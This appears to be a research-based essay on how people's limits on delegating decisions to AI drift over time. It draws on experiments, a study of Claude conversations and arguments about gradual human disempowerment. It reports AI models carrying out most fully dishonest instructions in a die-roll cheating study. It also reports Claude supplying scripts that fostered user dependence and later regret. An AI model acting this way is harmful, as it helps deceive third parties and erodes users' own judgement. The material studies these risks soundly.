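To test this view properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and compare the limits they state with what they let AI do. Wheeler and colleagues want long studies of this kind, and parts of the method already exist. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) records delegation as it happens instead of asking people about it, and *DoubleAgents* questioned the same users before and after they worked with an agent.

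Before giving people an AI agent, the researchers would ask them which decisions they would keep for themselves. They would need to ask about specific cases, such as taking a tablet an hour earlier or later, as well as "medical decisions" in general, or they would miss any change in which cases people count as medical decisions.

For the next year, the agent's logs would record every change it proposed, how long the user looked at it, and whether she edited or refused it. She would also report some of the decisions she never brought to the agent. Every few months, the researchers would repeat the original questions. With the users' advance consent, the researchers would occasionally insert a harmless proposal that broke the user's own rule, to find out whether she was still reading. They would also randomly assign people to start with or without automatic approval, to separate the effect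 of the default from that of experience.

Suppose that after a year Maya still says an agent may not change her schedule, but she has approved 40 changes in about two seconds each. That would look like drift, and the researchers should then show her the log of approvals. If she is alarmed and takes the decisions back, her limit had shifted without her noticing. If she is unconcerned and says she never meant to rule out those changes, her original answer described her limit poorly. If she had instead refused most of the changes or taken them to her doctor, the habit view would be wrong about her, however often she used the agent for other things.

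The study would be hard to run on the most important decisions. Nobody should insert a bad proposal into a real medication schedule, so researchers would probably have to start with travel bookings and household bills, where people guard their decisions less closely.

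## The view that people hand over hard moral choices to avoid responsibility

People are much less willing to delegate moral decisions to AI than travel bookings. Few Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide on parole unsupervised, and Bigman and Gray found that people preferred a human to make life-and-death decisions. But most people who answer such questions will never have to make these decisions, and a parole board member who does might feel differently about AI.

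Suppose Maya has to decide whether her father should move into a care home. She has always said that a person should make that kind of decision, but she might still ask her AI agent to choose, and then tell her brother that she went with its answer. This would save her little time, and she has no evidence that the agent is good at such decisions, so she would gain only the relief of not having decided. On this view, people may be most tempted to drop the limits they state most firmly, because those limits cover the most painful choices.

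### Choosing which children to help

In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), two researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany report experiments that gave 5,639 people a moral decision and a way to avoid making it. The choice was between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children. Either donation could save a life, and the instructions explained that an independent evaluator rated both charities among the best places to give. Participants who did nothing for 20 seconds were counted as choosing the net. The money did not come out of participants' earnings, and the researchers carried out the decision for about one participant in ten.

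Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision. Half could give it to an AI, and the other half to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would then copy. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how well it chose. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity received the money.

In the first study, of 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could use the AI and 6.75% when they could use another person. In the second study, which drew on broader samples in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Hüholt and Szech also checked whether fewer people delegated to another person because they were reluctant to burden a stranger. They told a further group that the stranger had already chosen and wouldn't have to do anything, but this made almost no difference.

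More people handed over a moral decision when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to a person, which is the reverse of what Bigman and Gray's results would suggest. But more than 70% still decided for themselves. The person was a stranger who knew no more about charities than the participants did, so people who preferred the AI to the stranger might still prefer an expert to both.

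### Whether responsibility was the reason

To find out whether people were trying to avoid responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the donation hypothetical for about half of the participants in the second study, who only had to say whether they would delegate. Afterwards, everyone rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5, including those who never had the option of using it.

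| | AI available: delegated | Person available: delegated | AI available: rating of AI | Person available: rating of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% | 2.81 | 2.47 |
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% | 2.63 | 2.47 |

When the donation was real, delegation to the AI rose by about four percentage points and delegation to a person fell by about five. Convenience can't explain this, because delegating to a person would have saved just as much effort. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel that if a human is going to decide, they should do it themselves, but that they see an AI as a different kind of procedure. People who delegated felt less responsible than those who didn't, by about three-quarters of a point out of five if they had used a person and a full point if they had used the AI. But they may have felt less responsible before they delegated.

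Real stakes have a small effect. A quarter of people said they would give the hypothetical decision to an AI, so a survey would have underestimated the share who did so with real stakes by only about four percentage points.

Another result counts against the view. If people delegate to escape painful choices, they should do it more when the choice is more painful. Half of the participants in the first study had to decide which of two donations to destroy, rather than which to make, and they were no more likely than the other half to use the AI. But in the second study, 41.0% of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have just given up a decision have a reason to call it difficult.

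The reasons people gave in the first study also complicate this view. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. Almost the same number in each group of 400 admitted to avoiding responsibility. The main difference was that more people in the AI group thought their delegate would decide better, which is what we would expect if limits depend on performance.

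Hüholt and Szech reply that this belief is partly an excuse. The experiment randomly assigned who could use the AI and whose donation was real, so the groups should have started with the same opinion of AI. Yet people rated it highest when their donation was real and they could delegate the decision to the AI. They also had no reason to think the AI would choose better than a person. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, though the people who could use it were not told this.

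The difference between the real and hypothetical ratings was under a fifth of a point, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Because people gave their ratings after choosing, the experiment can't show whether a better opinion of AI led them to delegate or helped them feel better about it afterwards. But if Hüholt and Szech are right, a refusal to delegate based on doubts about AI's performance is less stable than it seems. Maya could stop doubting her agent because she wants to avoid making a decision herself, even if the agent hasn't improved.

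### Moral wiggle room

Behavioural economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for ambiguity that lets people make self-serving choices without having to think of themselves as selfish. The term comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes their best-known experiment, in which one person could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or split the money so that each got $5. Faced with this plain choice, 74% chose the equal split.

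In another version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's two payments were swapped, so that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $5. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding with a stricter design. Spiekermann mentions the more charitable interpretation that some people sincerely believe they have less of a duty to be fair when they aren't sure what their choice will do.

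Participants in the donation experiments didn't know how good the AI was, so they could tell themselves that they were choosing a better decision-maker rather than avoiding a decision. It is much harder to believe that a stranger picked at random would decide better.

Explaining how an AI decides could remove the ambiguity only if people read the explanation. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed people an AI's decision in a moral dilemma or a neutral case and let them choose whether to see the reasons. Most chose to see them, but those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, particularly when the AI had disagreed with them.

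### Cheating through a machine

The Karlsruhe participants had no money to gain by delegating. But in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who could earn more by lying. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin led the research, which consisted of 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants (Rahwan, 2025, *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*).

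In the main task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

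| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| By a machine following rules | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By a machine learning from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| By a machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

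To cheat by writing rules, a person has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two. With the dial, she can ask for more profit and leave the method to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis describes follow-up research which found that people misused such a setting less when it was labeled "maximize cheating", but that explaining how the system worked didn't reduce misuse.

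The 15% figure may make people look less honest than they are. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who picked a middle setting without much thought was classed as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers rather than these categories.

The experiments give less support to the idea that people delegate *in order to* avoid responsibility. Köbis and colleagues let 596 people choose whether to use the machine and expected more of them to do so if they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated whichever method was available. The dial offered the best excuse for cheating, yet it changed what people asked the machine to do without drawing more people to use it.

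People didn't clearly prefer to cheat through an AI rather than a person. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a chatbot and a human. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for the chatbot and those for the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, 695 people wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human to declare 85.0%. Compliance differed more. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while AI models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

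Participants in these two experiments reported for themselves and also delegated to both a human and a chatbot. Afterwards, 74% in each experiment said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Rahwan describes many participants as wanting to take the tasks back, which suggests that people who have crossed a limit may return to it.

But these participants hadn't chosen to delegate, because the experiment required everyone to try all three methods. They were also only stating a preference, and reporting ten die rolls is hardly more work than writing instructions for someone else to do it. In the experiment where people could choose, only about half kept the task. The 74% shows that trying delegation once doesn't make most people want more of it, but not that someone who gave up a difficult decision would ask for it back.

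### Whether AI takes the blame

Several experiments suggest that delegating is a poor way to avoid responsibility, because other people still blame the person who delegated. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held someone more responsible for a bad moral outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people found unfair offers even less appropriate from a machine acting on someone's behalf than from a human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who acted selfishly after taking advice received the same punishment whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

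The evidence is mixed. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated to a machine rather than a person. They also cite research in which people held AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. Maya might therefore sincerely feel that the agent chose the care home, while her brother thinks she did. Her relief could lead her to delegate again, even if nobody else accepts the excuse.

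### Recording the refusal first

None of these experiments closely resembles the decisions people most want to keep for humans. Participants in the die-roll task could gain 25 cents by cheating. The donation could save a child's life, but participants chose only once and would never meet the child. A doctor who decides to stop a treatment has to face the family afterwards, which could make her either more eager to hand over the decision or more ashamed to do so.

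A more basic problem is that nobody asked the participants beforehand whether AI should make such decisions. It may be that nobody dropped a limit, because the 27.8% who let an AI decide about the donation may never have objected to that, and everyone who did object may be among the 72.2% who decided for themselves.

Researchers could settle this by combining a survey with the donation experiment. They would first ask people which decisions AI should never make, listing the choice between two groups of sick children among a dozen others so that it didn't stand out. They would also ask how good people think AI is at moral decisions. A month later, they would give the same people the real donation decision and the option to delegate it. Another group would face the same choice without taking the survey, because people who have stated a limit may try to be consistent with it.

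Suppose 300 people say in the survey that AI should never make this choice. If only ten of them later delegate it, their limits have mostly held. If 90 do, many people drop a limit when the decision becomes real. To find out why, the researchers could give some of the 300 an easy choice that takes just as long, which would separate the wish to avoid responsibility from the wish to save effort. They could tell others that the AI only imitates earlier participants. If far fewer of those people delegated, those who weren't told had probably been relying on not knowing how the AI decides.

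A month later, the researchers would tell those who had delegated which charity the AI had chosen, and offer them a similar decision. Some might make this one themselves. Others might delegate again and now say that they had never objected to AI making such choices, which the researchers could compare with their survey answers.

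## When a moved limit is a loss and when it is learning

Following the same people over time can show that a limit has moved, but not whether the change was good or bad. A usage log, for example, would show only that a person delegates more than she used to. If she dropped a limit after good experience with AI, she may have learned that her worries were unfounded. But if she never decided to drop the limit and later noticed it was gone, she may have lost something she cared about.

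Suppose Maya once vowed never to let AI write to a grieving friend. When her friend Ruth's husband dies, Maya writes the first letters herself. One evening, when she is tired, she asks her agent to fix a clumsy opening, and a month later it is drafting whole messages. After a year it drafts a message to Ruth every Sunday, and Maya reads it, changes a word or two and sends it.

Maya may have learned that regular contact helps Ruth more than a perfect letter twice a year, and that her vow was getting in the way. Or she may have stopped doing something she believed friends owe each other, and no longer minds because she is used to it.

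### What there is to lose

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes two capacities that AI can erode in a particular area of someone's life. In that area, skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements, and authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences that are one's own. Maya could become worse at knowing what to say to someone in mourning, or she could stop caring whether the words are hers.

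Buijsman and colleagues accept some losses of this kind. A programmer who codes less well unaided may have no reason to complain if she writes better programs with AI. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. People can sometimes regain a skill once the AI is gone, but a change in values is harder to detect and repair.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also allow for harmless change. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS doesn't count, and deferring to someone else's judgement doesn't count in itself. By this definition, the Sunday messages harm Maya only if they rest on a false belief or conflict with her own values. But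 it is hard to find out what her own values are after she has been sending the messages for a year.

### Four tests

Four questions can help to separate learning from loss:

| Question | Evidence that Maya learned something | Evidence that she lost something |
|---|---|---|
| Would she endorse the change on reflection? | She rereads the year's messages and is glad she sent them | She rereads them and is ashamed |
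| Did she change her mind on accurate information? | Ruth knows how Maya writes the messages and likes getting them | Ruth thinks every word is Maya's |
| Could she still take the decision back? | She can write to Ruth alone next Sunday | She tries, and has no idea what to say |
| Would she have agreed if asked in advance? | She would have agreed to try it and ask Ruth | She would have been appalled to slide into it |

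Asking Maya whether she endorses the change has a weakness, because she would judge the messages by the values she has now. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a shift in values can be authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it, because otherwise they can't tell whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that favoured one side. Both the participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the AI's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

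An opinion about social media is much less personal than an idea of friendship, and one writing session is much shorter than a year. But Maya reads an AI's version of comforting words every Sunday, and she may come to judge her own clumsier sentences against it.

The test of accurate information works best if Maya's refusal was performance-based, for example if she expected an AI's messages to be cold. It is much less conclusive if she refused on principle. Ruth's thanks are also weak evidence if Ruth doesn't know that AI drafts the messages. Telling her might spoil the messages she has already received, so Maya has a reason to avoid finding out what Ruth would think if she knew.

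Whether Maya could take the decision back depends partly on her writing skill, which people may lose if they stop writing for themselves, and partly on what Ruth expects. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, point out that technology changes what people in a relationship expect of each other, as when workplace email led people to expect prompt replies. Ruth now expects to hear from Maya every week and might feel abandoned if Maya returned to two letters a year. To avoid that, Maya would have to write far more than she did before the agent helped her.

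Knowing whether Maya could go back wouldn't settle whether she has lost something. She might still be able to write to Ruth on her own but no longer see why she should. People also give up some skills for good without much harm. Being able to go back mainly limits the harm from a mistake, and in this case only partly, since Ruth goes through her first year of mourning only once.

Taken literally, the test of whether Maya would have agreed in advance gives her earlier self too much power. When she made the vow, she would have said no, because that is what the vow meant. Every dropped limit would then count as a loss rather than as learning.

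A fairer question is whether the earlier Maya would have agreed to the way her mind changed. She might well have accepted an experiment in which she told Ruth what she was doing and stopped if Ruth disliked it, but she is unlikely to have agreed to use the agent whenever she was tired until the vow stopped bothering her. Her answer would also depend on how someone described the change to her. She might have accepted each small step, from a better opening line to a first draft, and refused the arrangement they led to. The present Maya also has to guess what her earlier self would have said.

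### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

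| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential distortion of actions is closest to Maya's case. It most often took the form of a ready-to-send script and most often concerned personal relationships. In some conversations, users asked for one romantic message after another, and Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

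These rates don't show how many people have lost a limit. A user who has never objected to AI writing her love letters counts the same as one who swore she would never allow it. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could have seen Maya's year of messages as about 50 small requests for help. The model's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

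Some users did say they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. These users come closest to failing the first test, since they later disowned what they had sent. There are probably more of them, because a person whose message went badly has little reason to tell the chatbot.

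The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when conversations showed signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards.

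The gap exists partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of actual distortion, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had adopted a false belief, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated their conversations above average, so a high rating doesn't show that a user learned something.

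The researchers found no visible distortion of users' value judgements in the December conversations. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it.

Anthropic emphasises that users mostly asked for these scripts and verdicts and rarely pushed back, so it describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This could be learning or loss. A user who asks for a script may have sensibly decided that she is bad at writing messages, or she may have stopped trusting her own judgement.

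Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether people were relying on Claude more, felt freer to discuss personal matters, or had changed which conversations they rated.

### When using AI changes the standard

The main problem with asking people whether they are happy with a moved limit is older than AI. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter that dates from 1983, Elster (2016) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, yet if wants are all that matter, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he means an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out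 of reach.

The fable fits some AI users closely. A person who can't afford a therapist might talk to a chatbot instead and gradually decide that a therapist wouldn't have helped anyway. Her satisfaction with the chatbot would be real, but it would be weak evidence that she had lost nothing.

It fits Maya less well, because her agent gave her a new option and took none away. But she is short of time, and if she is too busy to write to Ruth properly, she may decide that personal letters never mattered much, which spares her the guilt of not writing them.

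Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such preferences undermine autonomy because their influence is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. This suggests a stricter version of the first test, in which a friend not only asks Maya whether she approves of the messages but also points out that she stopped caring about the vow in the same month that her job became busier. A sour-grapes preference shouldn't last once she accepts that explanation, so if she accepts it and still thinks Ruth is better off, her new view has passed the stricter test. She would still be judging the explanation by her present values, so the stricter test only reduces the problem.

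Danaher and Sætra describe how the standard can change for a whole society. Their best-known example is contraception. Before it was cheap and effective, sex outside marriage carried a high risk of unwanted pregnancy, which was one reason for the taboo against it. By some estimates, contraception cut the yearly risk from over 85% to under 5%, and the taboo largely disappeared. Danaher and Sætra say they are describing what people believe is right, which may not be what is right.

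AI similarly makes it easier to write to someone in grief. If many people did as Maya does, a weekly message drafted by AI might become ordinary good manners, and her old vow might seem as odd as refusing to use a telephone. Maya and everyone she knew would then approve of her behaviour. But Danaher and Sætra suggest that people may value truth more when it becomes harder to find, and letters that a friend clearly wrote herself could likewise become more precious as they become rare.

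Their earlier article, *Technology and moral change* (2022), adds that people may substitute one value for another when technology changes how hard each is to achieve. Maya might have given up personal attention for reliability. That could be a good exchange for Ruth, but Maya should at least know she has made it.

How Maya thinks of the arrangement may also matter. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts influence how a technology changes people's morals, and gives "brain death" as an example. Maya's vow hardly seems to apply if she thinks of the agent as helping her with wording, but if she thinks of it as a ghostwriter, she breaks the vow every Sunday.

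### Prejudice or habituation

Maya made her vow before she had read any of her agent's messages. She may have imagined that they would read like greeting cards, or disliked the idea only because it was unfamiliar. A limit isn't wiser because it came first, and someone who defends every early limit will end up defending many prejudices. Maya's new view began on an evening when she was tired, but that doesn't discredit it. Many people who accept sex outside marriage would deny that cheap contraception made them abandon their real values, even if it helped change their minds.

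But comfort also grows with repetition, whether or not the thing repeated is good. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors than people who had worked without it, even after the researchers took the AI away, and those who trusted it more made more errors. Their trust didn't mean they had learned anything true about the images. Sharma and colleagues warn that getting used to AI gradually could hide its downsides until people depend on it.

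Maya's comfort would be better evidence of learning if bad news could still disturb it. Suppose she tells Ruth about the agent, and Ruth says she feels fobbed off. If Maya dropped her vow because she thought the messages helped Ruth, she should now stop sending them or change how she writes them. If she finds a new justification and carries on, she had probably just got used to sending them. The vow can be tested in a similar way. If Maya made it because she feared the messages would be cold and generic, reading good ones should have weakened it. If they didn't, she was acting on either a principle or a prejudice.

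Ruth might also say that she guessed months ago and still looks forward to Sundays. That would be good evidence that Maya had learned something about what Ruth needs, though Maya could still feel she owes Ruth more than Ruth asks for.

When the evidence stays unclear, it can help to compare the harm each possible mistake would do. If Maya goes back to writing for herself unnecessarily, she loses some Sunday evenings. If she wrongly carries on using AI, Ruth may one day discover that it did most of the writing when she leaned on Maya for support. This favours the old limit, but only because Maya can still write to Ruth without AI. For someone who has no doctor and uses a chatbot to understand her symptoms, going back to an old limit could mean having no help at all.

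## What moving limits would mean for human control

Whether Maya writes to Ruth herself matters mainly to the two of them, but millions of similar choices can also change how much influence humans have over society. A patient who insists on seeing a doctor gives her hospital a reason to employ doctors, who can object to a bad policy or refuse to carry it out. If most patients stopped insisting, the hospital would need fewer doctors and could more easily ignore the ones it kept, although no patient would have chosen this outcome.

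Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future in roughly this way. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours restates the argument's six steps in plain terms in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*.

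### From small handovers to lost control

| Step in the argument | Where people's limits matter |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and other large systems broadly serve human interests | Not at this step |
| They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought | People have this influence only while they make the choices and do the work |
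| Systems that rely less on people will serve them less well | Each decision people hand over reduces the reliance |
| AI may pursue the goals it is given more ruthlessly than people would, and win key roles because of it | A person who has kept the decision can refuse to go that far |
| When one system stops serving people, others may follow | A limit that holds in one area can come under pressure from another |
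| Humans could permanently lose their influence and, in the extreme case, die out | People may no longer be able to take decisions back |

The second step is the least obvious, since people usually think of voting and spending as their means of control. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed also gives people control. In a later blog post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues more briefly that civilisation serves humans mostly because humans are useful to it.

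Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so a government that treats people badly enough risks losing their money and cooperation. If AI did most of the work and policing, the government could ignore its citizens with less risk, even if it still held elections.

Nobody has seen a state that doesn't need people, so the third step is hard to check. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway has stayed a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, though, and it still needs Norwegians to run the state.

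The argument applies even if everyone keeps to their stated limits on parole and medicine. Few people ever objected to AI booking flights or answering customer complaints, but handing over that work also reduces the need for humans, so people could still lose some of their influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on one of two familiar dangers: AI doesn't do what people want, or a small group of humans ends up with power. Without those dangers, people might lose their jobs but still direct the economy through their votes, taxes and investments. The post treats one account as distinct and worth considering, in which AI is somewhat misaligned with human wishes but never seeks power.

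One reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Every British law still needs the king's assent, but he doesn't decide what the laws say. People could end up with the same nominal final say over institutions that AI runs. But the history of the monarchy also supports the critics, since English kings didn't lose their power by signing things inattentively. Charles I lost his in a civil war he fought to keep it.

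To settle this dispute, researchers would need to find an institution whose AI systems reliably follow instructions, then see whether its directors can change course when they want to. If they can, the critics are probably right that the danger lies in disobedient AI or in who gives the orders. If the directors keep approving the AI's proposals because they no longer understand the alternatives, human influence can fade even when the AI is obedient and nobody has seized power.

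### How often people take decisions back

How much control people keep depends on both how often they hand decisions to AI and how often they take them back. A simple model with invented rates can illustrate this.

Suppose a person starts with 20 kinds of decision that she reserves, such as medical treatment, voting and choosing a school. Each year, she has a 5% chance of releasing each kind she still reserves, and a 1% chance of taking back each kind she has released. If she reserves R kinds this year, the average for next year is:

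0.95R + 0.01(20 − R)

She would have 19 left after one year and about 12 after ten. The decline slows because she has fewer kinds left to release and more that she could take back. It stops when she takes back as many each year as she releases. If R is the number she has left, that happens when 0.05R = 0.01(20 − R), or when R is about 3.3.

| Chance of releasing, per year | Chance of taking back, per year | Reserved after 10 years | Reserved after 50 years | Reserved in the long run |
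|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 12.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 15.6 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 13.5 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0% | 12.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The long-run number depends only on the ratio between the two chances. If both are halved, the person loses her decisions more slowly but still ends up with 3.3. If the two chances are equal, she keeps 10.

The model also shows that a ten-year study could miss the long-run outcome if it only counted how many kinds of decision people still reserved. If she releases 5% a year, she still reserves between 12.0 and 13.5 kinds after ten years, whether she takes back none, 1% or 5% a year. In the long run, however, she keeps none, about three or ten, respectively.

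With a 1% chance of taking decisions back from AI, the average person would do so only 0.4 times in ten years, compared with 1.7 times with a 5% chance. Researchers would therefore need many participants and a record of each time someone takes a decision back. Evidence about taking decisions back matters as much as evidence about delegating them, but it is much scarcer. Some participants in the die-roll experiments said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, but they were only stating an intention.

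Real rates probably wouldn't stay constant. Someone who is out of practice at making a decision may find it harder to take back, and harder still if everyone around her now expects AI to make it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models Kulveit and colleagues' central loop more formally, with a person's reliance on AI advice changing over time.

People could also become more likely to take decisions back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for treating people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, screenwriters used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. Jedlička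 adds that the workers threatened today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

But as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also describes how societies get locked into early choices. Britain set a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and once tracks, trains and routines depend on one gauge, changing it is very expensive. Similarly, if a hospital dismissed its diagnosticians and rebuilt its departments around AI, its patients might later want human diagnosis back and find no one left to provide it.

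The aftermath of serious AI failures would show which effect is stronger. After a scandal, an organisation may well put people back in charge of the decisions that went wrong. If those people were still making the decisions five years later, resistance would be stronger than Kulveit and colleagues allow. If most organisations quietly returned to AI once the news coverage faded, the gradual scenario would look more likely.

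### Whether keeping a few weighty decisions is enough

How much control a person loses by handing over 17 of 20 reserved decisions depends on how important those 17 are. Someone who has handed over her flights, subscriptions and calendar could still decide about her medical treatment, her vote and her children's school. If she never released those three, and the rates in the first row of the table applied to the other 17, she would reserve about six of the 20 in the long run, including those three.

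Some evidence suggests that people guard what matters most to them. Programmers reject Claude's plans far more often than its individual commands, and Anthropic found that people with more expertise in a coding session get more work from Claude per instruction. An expert can apparently hand over most of the work because she knows what to ask for. People who run large organisations have likewise always relied on others to carry out their decisions.

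Kulveit and colleagues' second step suggests that leaving a few people with the final say may not be enough. If institutions respond to people because they need a great deal of human work, those few can't replace the influence that people had through their work. Small decisions also shape large ones. A minister may sign every law herself, but if AI drafts the bills, summarises the objections and predicts the effects, she chooses among options that AI has prepared. A parole board that reads only an AI's summary of each prisoner's file has the same problem.

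Such a loss could also be hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. For example, a commander who approves every strike seems to be in control, but to confirm this, an observer would need to know who chose the targets and whether she could have chosen different ones.

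A government could test this on a small scale by automating the routine work in half of its benefits offices, chosen at random, while leaving officials in charge of appeals in all of them. Researchers could then compare how the offices responded when parliament changed the rules or claimants complained about an unfair rule, and how many wrong decisions the officials overturned. Keeping officials in charge of appeals would have been enough if the automated offices responded as well as the others, but not if they carried on as before while officials signed off their decisions. Even a good result wouldn't show what happens when a whole state stops needing its citizens' work.

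### Whether competition makes personal limits irrelevant

Competition may lead firms to hand decisions to AI even if nobody's personal convictions about delegation change, because firms that keep people in charge could do worse. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, so its rivals adopt AI too. Later, a company's board tries to go against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy.

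*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts something similar for individuals, who will outsource decisions to AI until making their own seems illogical because it only leads to worse outcomes. This prediction applies best to people who refuse to delegate because they doubt AI's performance. It applies less to those who would accept a worse outcome to make the choice themselves, though they may find that harder to do at work than at home.

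Competition could shift important work away from what people want even if AI doesn't replace people completely. Sharma and colleagues expect humans to compete first with teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

Anthropic shows that an organisation can delegate to AI quickly even while worrying publicly about the consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, yet in *When AI builds itself* the company describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

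IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains what "led" means on Anthropic's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

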